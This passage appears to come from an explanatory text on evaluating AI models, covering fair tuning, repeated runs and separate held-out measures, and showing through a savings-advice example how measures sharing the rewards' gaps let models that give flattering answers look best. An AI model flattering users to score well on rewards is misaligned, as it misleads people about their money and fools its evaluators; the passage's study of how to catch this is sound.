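To make the comparison fair, the team should spend as much effort tuning the weights without the channel as with it. It should repeat each run, since two runs with identical settings can give different results. It also needs two sets of held-out measures, one for choosing the weights and one for the final comparison. If it uses the same measures for both, the re-optimised models will look better than they are.

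Even a careful version of this test fails if the held-out measures have the same gaps as the rewards. Suppose the team in the savings example tunes and judges its models by accuracy plus pleasantness. The four models then score 11, 15, 11 and 15, in the order of the table. Both models with the new channel give the flattering answer, but the team would conclude that it should add the channel, with or without re-optimising. More training runs or users would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

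The final measures therefore need to come from somewhere else. For savings advice, the team could contact a few hundred users six months later and ask what happened to their money. It could also let experienced testers use the models without a checklist, and take any unease they report seriously even when every score looks good.
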